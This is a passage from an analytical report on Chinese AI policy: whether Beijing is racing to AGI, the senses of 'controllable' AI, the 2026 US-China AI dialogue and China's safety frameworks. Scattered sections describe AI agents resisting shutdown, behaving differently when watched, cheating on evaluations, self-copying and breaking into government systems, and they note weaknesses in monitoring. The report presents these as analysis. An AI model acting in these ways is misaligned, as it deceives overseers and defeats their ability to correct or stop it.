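Production figures need similar care. Sun (2026), a reporter for the statistics bureau's newspaper, wrote that China made 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, up 23.1% on a year earlier, and attributed much of the growth to demand for AI. The count covers all integrated circuits, so a cheap washing-machine chip adds as much to it as an advanced AI processor. Sun treated computing power as a source of economic growth because data centres create demand for chips and equipment. That would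 be a reason to build data centres even if larger models stopped improving.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

The argument that it is not can be put in three steps:

1. Leaders who expected enough computing power to produce AGI within a few years would concentrate chips, choose a few companies as champions and keep the best work secret.
2. China's leaders have mostly spread computing power, supported many companies and encouraged open-source AI, in which developers publish their models for others to use.
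3. So they probably do not expect AGI within a few years, or at least are not organising the country around it.

The conclusion can only be probable, because leaders can believe something and fail to act on it. They might disagree about how to proceed, or lack the chips. Each observation also has another possible explanation.

| What leaders expecting AGI soon might do | What outsiders can observe | Another explanation |
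|---|---|---|
| Concentrate chips | Free computing power for many firms, alongside support for very large clusters | China has too few advanced chips, or hides its largest clusters |
| Choose a few champions | Broad support for companies and competition among them | Officials do not yet know which company will succeed |
| Tighten secrecy | Support for open-source models | A country that is behind gains users and goodwill by sharing |

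Open source is the most persuasive of the three. In Shanghai, Xi urged other countries to encourage it, and under AI Plus, universities are to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. If China's leaders were convinced that the next few models would decide who dominates the world, they would be giving away a great deal by promoting open source. But openness gives away less while Chinese models trail American ones, and Beijing could restrict publication later if that changed.

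Kristy Loke's point that Beijing did not pick AGI champions after ChatGPT is the most direct support for the argument. In DigiChina's forum, she also said that the state gives strong support but accepts that markets produce the breakthroughs, and she found no change of strategy after DeepSeek's success. Geopolitechs adds that the 2025 study session was the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed a company-led AI innovation system. Chinese research had traditionally relied on universities and state institutes. Company-led research is compatible with a race, but a state would not run a secret crash programme this way.

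Several later accounts broadly agree with her. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, wrote that Chinese officials were focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have promoted the idea of a race because they want looser regulation and military contracts, and that the idea may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities. The companies' motives are a reason to check the claim of a race, but it could still be true.

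On the other side, Paul Triolo summed up the mood of Xi and the Politburo in 2025 as "game on for AI supremacy", and Johanna Costigan saw tacit support for AGI. Both views are closer to Loke's than they may appear, and the disagreement is more about the leaders' motives than about what the state was doing. A government can compete hard for leadership in AI by making its own chips and getting every factory to use AI, without betting on AGI by a particular date. Costigan's claim that Beijing would accept AGI is also weaker than a claim that it is racing to build it.

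#### Could export controls explain it?

Leaders who wanted to race might emphasise applications because they lacked the chips to do anything else. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) calls American chip restrictions one big reason American laboratories are ahead. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing in other ways because of both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. If both matter, the leaders' emphasis on applications is weak evidence of what they would do with unlimited chips.

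The objection is weaker against the evidence about distribution. Spreading chips out hurts a large training project more when they are scarce, so leaders in a hurry should concentrate them more. Offering 2,000 chips on a public platform is only a small exception, but the broader aim of making computing power accessible to all also favors spreading it out.

Export controls make it hard to rule out a slower plan for reaching AGI. Building a domestic chip industry and training scientists both take years. Leaders who expected AGI in fifteen years would do both and encourage people to use AI in the meantime, much as China's leaders do today. The evidence that they don't expect AGI soon is therefore stronger than the evidence that they don't want it eventually.

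#### Could there be a hidden programme?

China keeps many military and scientific projects secret, so public documents cannot rule out a secret AGI project. A plan, a budget line or a small group of researchers would be easy to hide. A frontier training cluster would be harder to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of advanced chips, which China has trouble obtaining. But the public can't see how large companies or the armed forces allocate their chips, so a smaller cluster could go unnoticed.

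The possibility of a secret programme should lower confidence in the conclusion, but it is not evidence that one exists. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks anxiety about China makes Americans too ready to believe it has a hidden advantage. She points out that Chinese models were consistently behind American ones in evaluations over the previous year, and warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements or resources for useful capabilities. Her warning also applies to announced plans, because how much hundreds of billions of dollars in promised finance would help at the frontier depends on what the money buys.

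#### Did priorities change in 2026?

The leaders sounded more urgent that year. Xi began his first regional trip of 2026, on 9 February, at a technology park in suburban Beijing, where he inspected AI and robotics. Xinhua reporters Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a slogan in the exhibition hall against waiting, standing by or slackening. Xi said there that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

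Xi's remark is good evidence that he wanted to depend less on American technology, but much weaker evidence that he wanted to build AGI first. Concentrating resources is a long-standing Party slogan, and Xi applied it to technological self-reliance. The park houses about a thousand companies, whose products include operating systems, databases and servers as well as supercomputers.

The language grew more competitive in September. Mint reported that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown that month, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising fearmongering and confrontation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian, in an article relayed by Enikos,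 that Beijing regarded AI as a core national capability and saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's lead.

A government can refuse to slow down without racing, though. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and Washington to maintain its chip restrictions, and a government interested only in economic growth would have rejected those terms too.

Even so, outsiders have begun to reconsider the question. In *How China Thinks About AI*, an article based on interviews with a dozen specialists, Thompson (2026) recalled that several AI experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, jacquesthibs (2026) wrote that by November that description no longer fit some Chinese companies. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training",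 and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI, but not in an intelligence far beyond people's.

Companies with these ambitions can race even if the Politburo does not. They have their own chips and investors, and the cheap electricity, finance and computing power that the state provides will help them whatever its leaders believe. Evidence about Zhipu or Tencent therefore doesn't show what Xi believes, although company founders do meet him and can tell him what they expect.

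The best sign of change inside the Party is an article published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's most authoritative journal. It discusses an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), which in the stronger sense means AI advancing very rapidly, perhaps by improving itself, though some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean just a burst of progress. The article brings to officials' attention an idea that was missing from Xi's speeches in January and July. jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article is too recent to have affected how the state distributes chips or whether it lets companies publish their best models, and a decision to race would have to change at least one of those.

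## What the leaders mean by keeping AI under control

China's leaders have called for "controllable" (可控) AI since at least 2018, years before Qiushi published its article on an "intelligence explosion" in November 2026. In Chinese policy the word often concerns chips, companies or weapons, though English readers may take it to mean preventing humans from losing control of machines. Readers therefore have to work out each time who is supposed to control what.

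### Four kinds of control

The word 可控 means "can be controlled". It leaves out both the controller and the test of success. Official texts use it, and longer phrases built on the same idea, for four different things:

- **Supply-chain control.** China can make and maintain its own chips and software. It lacks this control if an American export rule can stop a Chinese data centre from expanding.
- **State control.** The authorities decide what AI systems may tell the public and what companies may release. They lose it if a popular chatbot repeats banned political claims and its maker does nothing.
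- **Military command.** A person decides when to use force. An automated system that fired a missile without an order would break this rule, however simple the system was.
- **Control of advanced AI.** People can direct, correct and stop an AI system even if it is better than they are at most tasks. They lose this control if an agent misleads the engineers who supervise it, or gets around their attempts to shut it down.

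When AI safety researchers warn about loss of control, they usually mean that people could lose control of an advanced AI system itself. Controlling the supply of chips or the model's political content does not prevent that. A Chinese company could train a model entirely on Chinese chips, filter its political answers to satisfy the censors, and still find that the model hid its mistakes from the company's engineers. Conversely, a model running on American chips might do exactly what its Chinese owner wanted.

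The phrase "under human control" (处于人类控制之下) is narrower than "controllable" because it names humans as the controllers, so it hardly fits a dispute about chips. But it doesn't specify which humans. It covers both an official who orders a company to withdraw a chatbot and a military officer who approves a target.

Leaders also talk about preventing "abuse" and "misuse", often right next to mentions of control. But a model that helps a terrorist make a poison is under human control, because it is following the terrorist's instructions. To prevent misuse, a government has to monitor users and restrict what models will do for them, which is closer to state control than to the problem of a model that doesn't follow anyone's instructions.

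### How one text moves between them

Xi used "controllable" in two senses at the April 2025 study session. "Independent and controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software referred to control of the supply chain, while "safe, reliable and controllable" AI could mean state control, control of advanced AI or both. Counting how often he mentions control to measure his concern about controlling AI would therefore include remarks about chips.

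In his Shanghai keynote of July 2026, he moves more quickly from what could be control of advanced AI to the supply chain. A single paragraph begins with his call for AI to be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and ends with his complaint about American restrictions.

There are two plausible explanations for the use of such a broad word. It is useful in a text that many ministries have to carry out, because the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the armed forces can each apply it to their own work. It may also reflect how the leaders think. The Party expects to lead in every field, so it may see a chip supply that foreigners can cut off, a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions and an agent that ignores its operators as one problem, because all three are outside its control. Leaders who think this way could sincerely fear loss of control without having considered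 what is special about advanced AI.

In 2025 the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported that Beijing had adopted DeepSeek's cheaper models as part of a push for what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". That term is clearer than "control" because it can only refer to who owns and runs the technology.

### Statements to foreign audiences, 2023 to 2025

| Date | Statement | Wording on control | Most likely meaning |
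|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Control of advanced AI, possibly state control |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Control of advanced AI |
| November 2024 | Understanding between Xi and Joe Biden | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Military command |
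| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Reliable brakes as a condition for acceleration | Unclear; managing risk in general |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang in Shanghai | Progress weighed against security risks | Balance between growth and risk; supply-chain control in the remarks on chips |

The Global AI Governance Initiative is the most useful of these texts because it gives some context for its wording about human control. That wording appears in a sentence calling on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, to use accurate data, and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. People will find it hard to control a system whose behaviour they cannot explain or predict, so the sentence at least hints at a reason why control might fail. The same measures would also help a regulator find out why a chatbot had given a forbidden answer.

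The rest of the initiative covers the other kinds of control, so a diplomat could truthfully quote it in a meeting about any of them. It objects to countries using AI to manipulate public opinion abroad, urges large countries to be prudent with military AI, and opposes disruption of the AI supply chain.

The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, more explicitly attributes the risk to incomplete understanding of what frontier models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It also mentions alignment with human intent. But many governments negotiated the text, and China's representative was Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. China's endorsement is therefore good evidence that the science ministry was aware of these ideas, but weak evidence about the Politburo.

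#### Nuclear weapons

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state radio, reported that the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The talks were not thought to have covered decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

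Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden did cover them. The White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Financial reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, so both governments had confirmed it in writing.

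This is the clearest case of military command in the series, and it requires very little understanding of frontier AI. Even a simple computer program that launched missiles when a radar reported an attack would break the rule. But the rule would allow a president to approve a strike that a machine recommends, with six minutes to decide and no time to check the machine's reasoning, because a human would still have made the decision. Washington had been pressing a reluctant Beijing to discuss nuclear arms for months, so the subject reflects American priorities at least as much as Xi's.

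#### Ding's brakes and Li's balance

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving, saying that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. Foreign safety advocates liked the remark because a Standing Committee member was arguing that safety makes progress possible rather than holding it back.

The brake comparison fits the policy better than the technology. Brakes fail because they wear out or were badly built, but an AI system could also fail to stop because it has learned that stopping would keep it from its goal. Someone who thinks of AI as a car with brakes would ask for better engineering and inspection, which would help with many AI risks, but might overlook a system that behaves well during inspection and differently afterwards. One metaphor used before a business audience cannot show whether Ding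 knew of that problem. He also treated acceleration as the aim, in line with the official formula that gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

Li Qiang's speech to the World AI Conference that July was also about balance. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), Li called AI a new driver of growth, said that progress must be weighed against security risks, and asked for a global framework with broad support. He listed shortages of specialised chips and barriers to the movement of talent among the problems, and warned that AI must not become an exclusive game for a few countries or companies. These concerns are more about control of supply chains, or American dominance, than about the dangers of AI itself.

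Xi had the same emphasis at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that autumn. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to set rules and make AI a public good for the international community, Liberal.gr reported. So through 2025 China's top leaders mostly told foreigners that AI should be shared fairly, and they began to stress human control in 2026.

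### The 2026 talks with the United States

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but not about control.

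The two governments gave the job to their trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University called this practical because those teams already met often, and predicted that they would focus on export controls and model governance. The Geneva talks had been more diplomatic and scientific. The change matters for the meaning of "control" because trade negotiators work on chips and tariffs, and few are likely to know how an AI agent might evade its operators.

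Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' official accounts of the May summit and found that both governments claimed "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She called this a mutually useful ambiguity. The two governments could easily come to use "human control" in the same way.

#### September in Washington

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led a round of AI talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Chinese state media described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and reported them as part of consultations on trade, as in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. Because China accepted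 an American proposal, the system's design is not evidence of what worries Beijing.

On 24 September, at the White House with Trump, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". He put AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss, according to *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). An American official told the newspaper that Xi's words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

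The official may be right that concern was growing, but the phrase alone doesn't show it, because nearly the same wording had been in the Global AI Governance Initiative for three years and Xi had used it in Shanghai in July. Better evidence is that Xi now raised the matter himself, in public, beside Trump, who did not want to hear it. That morning Trump had posted that he intended to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same.

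In the private talks that followed, Xi proposed that the two sides exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and "jointly prevent abuse and misuse", according to the foreign ministry's account in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). Within a day, he had moved from keeping AI under human control to preventing people from misusing it. He may have regarded these as the same subject. Misuse is also easier for two rival governments to discuss, because each can blame criminals without admitting that its own laboratories might fail.

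China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, hold the next round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua listed the memorandum apart from the eight outcomes and did not connect it with AI, so the AI channel does not appear to be a military hotline.

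#### "Super Intelligence" or "AI"

The White House and China's State Council published almost identical sentences about the dialogue, but one used "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the other used "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
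| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Channel for emergencies | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Minimal limits are good; definitions not discussed (Trump) | AI always under human control (Xi) |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military action (Bessent) | Not mentioned in Xinhua's account as relayed by the press |

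In debates about AI safety, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI. So if China had signed on to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", that would not have shown that Beijing expects machines to surpass us.

Beijing politely kept its own term without saying whether it accepted the new one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Trump added that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. It added that the technology keeps developing and that all parties could seek consensus "in light of the latest situation", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

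Two days after the announcement, a foreign journalist asked whether China was changing its position. The journalist said China had always favoured a broad approach, including ethical rules and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the new dialogue looked like the narrower American approach of safety and warnings. Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to Washington. In the account by Sputnik's Chinese-language service, only the journalist mentions human control.

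Ding Xuexiang did not repeat his brakes metaphor either when he discussed AI with foreign executives, including Tim Cook, that October. Xinhua reported that he spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI and invited them to support the World AI Cooperation Organization for shared prosperity and common security. Evidently, not every leader had to mention human control yet whenever he discussed AI.

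#### Shenzhen, 19 November

Xi and Trump met for the third time that year at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that "AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relayed Xinhua. The September version had referred to control over the *development* of AI rather than AI itself. One word in the translation of a short public statement is not enough to show that the September version expressed a worry about AI systems that build better AI systems, though it could be read that way.

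English reports translate the other half of the sentence differently. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), also has Xi warning of "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) has "security risks". The Chinese word is probably *anquan* again, so Xi may have meant accidents, threats from enemies, or both.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal limits on AI were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (2026). But in his speech to the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. Foreign media, including Euronews in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), contrasted the two leaders. They did differ, but the sentence from Xi that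 Xinhua published proposed no particular regulation. A government could promise to keep AI under human control and rely entirely on its own laws.

#### Bessent's claim about military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

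He described the agreement in two ways during the interview. The first version covers any military decision made by AI, including choosing a supply route or jamming a radio. The second is much narrower: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Almost any government would accept that, because no army currently starts a war without a human order. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it includes a person who presses a button whenever a machine prompts him to.

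VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's sentence, as foreign and Chinese media relayed it, is about AI in general and does not mention weapons.

Bessent is still worth taking seriously. He was sitting beside Trump when the meeting began, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and he leads the American side of the AI talks. Xi accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, so extending it to other weapons would be consistent with that position.

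In 2024 a Chinese summary confirmed the point, but this time Beijing appears to have left it out. Bessent was also presenting the results of a trip that produced no major breakthrough. Trump admitted that the two had not discussed definitions, which makes a precise agreement less likely. The simplest explanation is that Xi repeated his usual line about human control, someone applied it to military decisions, and nobody on the Chinese side objected. Bessent could honestly have called that an agreement.

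So the claim is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment, and it fits badly with Xi's July call for the armed forces to use more unmanned technology, which did not mention human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster so that it can act before its opponents. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A useful agreement would have to begin with concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war, and Liao noted that these are lacking.

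#### What the dialogue has produced

The dialogue had produced plans by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If Chinese officials do exchange testing methods with Americans, outsiders may learn which dangers China tests for, which would be better evidence of what its officials understand than their speeches are.

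The speech also shows how the meaning of control can change in translation. etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026) rendered Bessent's phrase "human judgment in command" as ensuring that humans firmly control the technology (確保人類牢牢掌控該技術). The English suggests a person making the final decision, as in the army, while the Chinese sounds more like control of advanced AI. Bessent also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable.

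It was less clear whether the incident channel was already in place. Sputnik reported that the two countries "are establishing" it, whereas etnet described it as already existing. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, said the details were still to be settled. In September Berkowitz had pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, with preparations running through the trade talks.

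How the two governments define an incident will show which kind of control they have in mind. The channel will work much like older hotlines if the definition covers only attacks and military accidents. Including an agent that breaks out of a test environment and into other people's computers would mean both governments had accepted that an AI system can cause a crisis nobody ordered. Veja noted that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites that year, and that other laboratories had reported similar episodes. In the press accounts of his remarks in September and November, Xi does not mention any of these cases.

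The officials who have to define an AI incident may well spend most of their time on supply-chain control, because they are also negotiating over new American chip restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington limited remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

### Do the leaders say how control could be lost?

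An agent might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task, even if nobody had built it to preserve itself. A more capable agent would also be better at hiding what it was doing, so its makers would have to recognise the problem early.

In the statements discussed here, no top Chinese leader describes deception, self-replication, resistance to shutdown or anything similar. The leaders speak of AI getting out of control, and their remedy is to keep it under control.

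A few passages come closer to explaining why AI could be hard to control. The 2023 initiative links human control to explaining and predicting what AI does. The "inherent" risks in Xi's Shanghai speech may include flaws within the models. He also linked the need for control measures to the speed of progress, but from this officials can tell only when the danger grows, not why it does. The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these texts to mention alignment.

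Since April 2025 Xi has asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to AI risks. These measures work well for floods and epidemics, but less well for an AI system that behaves differently when it is being watched. A leader with that danger in mind would probably also ask for tests designed to catch deception, limits on what AI agents can access, and a way to shut them down that does not depend on their cooperation. Xi's phrase "technology monitoring" could include tests for deception, but he has not said that it does.

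American leaders were no more specific than Chinese leaders in the exchanges of 2026. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and Bessent wanted human judgment in command. Heads of government seldom explain mechanisms at summits, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also contained no explanation of how a computer might start a war.

Chinese scientists have been more explicit than the leaders about the risks of losing control of AI. In March 2024, a group including Andrew Yao met foreign colleagues in Beijing and called for red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, and against AI that misleads its makers about what it can do. Chinese technical bodies have since named loss of control in their own frameworks.

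## What the state did after the statements

Chinese agencies and state-backed groups have issued at least a dozen documents on AI safety since the Third Plenum called for oversight in July 2024. The binding ones deal mainly with content, cybersecurity and harm to users. Only the voluntary guidance covers loss of control, and no published rule appears to require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

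### The measures and their legal force

Companies in China must obey both laws (法), which the national legislature passes, and "measures" (办法), which regulators issue. "Opinions" (意见) set policy for officials to carry out. Standards marked GB/T are recommendations, though a regulator may use one to judge whether a company has met a binding rule.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and TC260 wrote most of the documents in the table. The CAC regulates the internet, and TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under its guidance.

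| Date | Measure | Issuing body | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance | Content, misuse, cybersecurity, loss of control |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AI Industry Alliance; 17 companies | Voluntary | Testing in general |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Central Committee and State Council | Plan for officials | "AI security", undefined |
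| March 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC and others | Binding | Content |
| April 2025 | Basic security standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654 | TC260 | Recommended standard | Mostly content |
| July 2025 | Updated commitments | China AI Safety and Development Association | Voluntary | Misuse |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT | Guidance | All four, with more on misuse and loss of control |
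| September 2025 | Emergency guidelines for generative AI services | TC260 | Guidance | Cybersecurity and other incidents |
| 2025 | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | CAC | Binding | Cybersecurity |
| October 2025, in force January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law amendments | National legislature | Binding | Cybersecurity; AI risk in general |
| April 2026, in force 15 July | Interim measures on human-like AI services | CAC and others | Binding | Harm to users |
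| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents | CAC and others | Policy document | Cybersecurity; agents exceeding their permissions |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance | All four, with more on agents |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project, gives the framework's purpose as implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the same purpose for the series and does not mention the plenum. Although the timing suggests a connection, the drafters had probably started work before the plenum met.

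A state newspaper reported that the second version came out on 15 September 2025, during the national cybersecurity week (Lin, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025). TC260 wrote it with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, and with help from research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). Political content is still prominent, but the drafters added or expanded passages on lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and criminals who use open-source models to train malicious ones.

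The word "control" is as ambiguous here as in the leaders' speeches. The drafters warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They meant that terrorists might learn from an AI system how to build such weapons, which is a form of misuse, and they proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. They also discussed people losing control of the AI itself. For that, they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and developers to provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but these remedies have the same weakness as Ding Xuexiang's brakes.

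TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, two months before the Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion". Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should be alert to the possibility that its speed and direction will outrun human prediction and control. The Korean news site OhmyNews reports, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, that the framework also deals with models that cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down. Officials below the Politburo have therefore described in writing the mechanisms that the leaders leave out.

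Much of the new material is about agents. An appendix on managing them recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure. These controls would limit the damage from a disobedient agent if it could not bypass them.

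The leaders and the technical bodies borrow wording from each other. The third version's drafters say they are seeking answers to four "questions of the times" (时代之问), evidently the four that Xi asked in Shanghai two months earlier. But Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) matches two of the framework's three categories; the third is risks in application. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the 2025 version had already added secondary, or "derivative", risks, so Xi's speechwriters probably took the phrase from the committee's work. The phrase may refer to flaws within models, as Rebecca Arcesati thought it might, but according to OhmyNews the inherent risks also include foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies.

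Wen says the framework is "not mandatory", though regulators may use it as a benchmark. The framework also doesn't put safety ahead of growth. In its opening principles, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of its work.

Such guidance can become firmer rules quite quickly. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to apply it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect later in 2025. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. So far, though, the quickest results have been standards on content.

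The government cites the framework as evidence of action. In September 2026, when reporters asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about warnings from American AI researchers, he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and mentioned the framework released the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

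### AI in the emergency management system

Since the early 2000s China has managed disasters under a scheme known as "One Plan, Three Systems" (一案三制), which combines emergency plans with institutions, working procedures and laws. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose a way to extend it to frontier AI. The Emergency Response Law divides an emergency into four phases, and each has an equivalent for AI:

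1. **Prevention and preparedness.** For a fire, this means fire-resistant buildings. For frontier AI, a developer would decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** China's earthquake agency watches for tremors. An AI developer would test its models at set intervals and watch for suspicious requests from users, while data centres would look for signs of a model copying itself.
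3. **Response and rescue.** The developer would restrict or suspend the model and report to the authorities. Data centres could cut off the computing power that an escaped model needs to spread.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators would find out what failed without trying to assign blame, so that people speak honestly, and companies and officials would rehearse for the next emergency.

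The proposal centres on "frontier safety policies", which several American AI companies already have. Such a policy is a set of if-then promises. For example, a company might promise that if a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until it has added particular safeguards.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it also includes network data security, where most incidents kill nobody. Zhang and colleagues also set their threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, far below human extinction.

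The most detailed follow-up is TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But TC260 had published a draft in December 2024, four months before Xi told the Politburo that China needed monitoring, warning and emergency response. Xi was endorsing work that had already begun, which supports Wagner and Zhou's view that he amplified existing policy.

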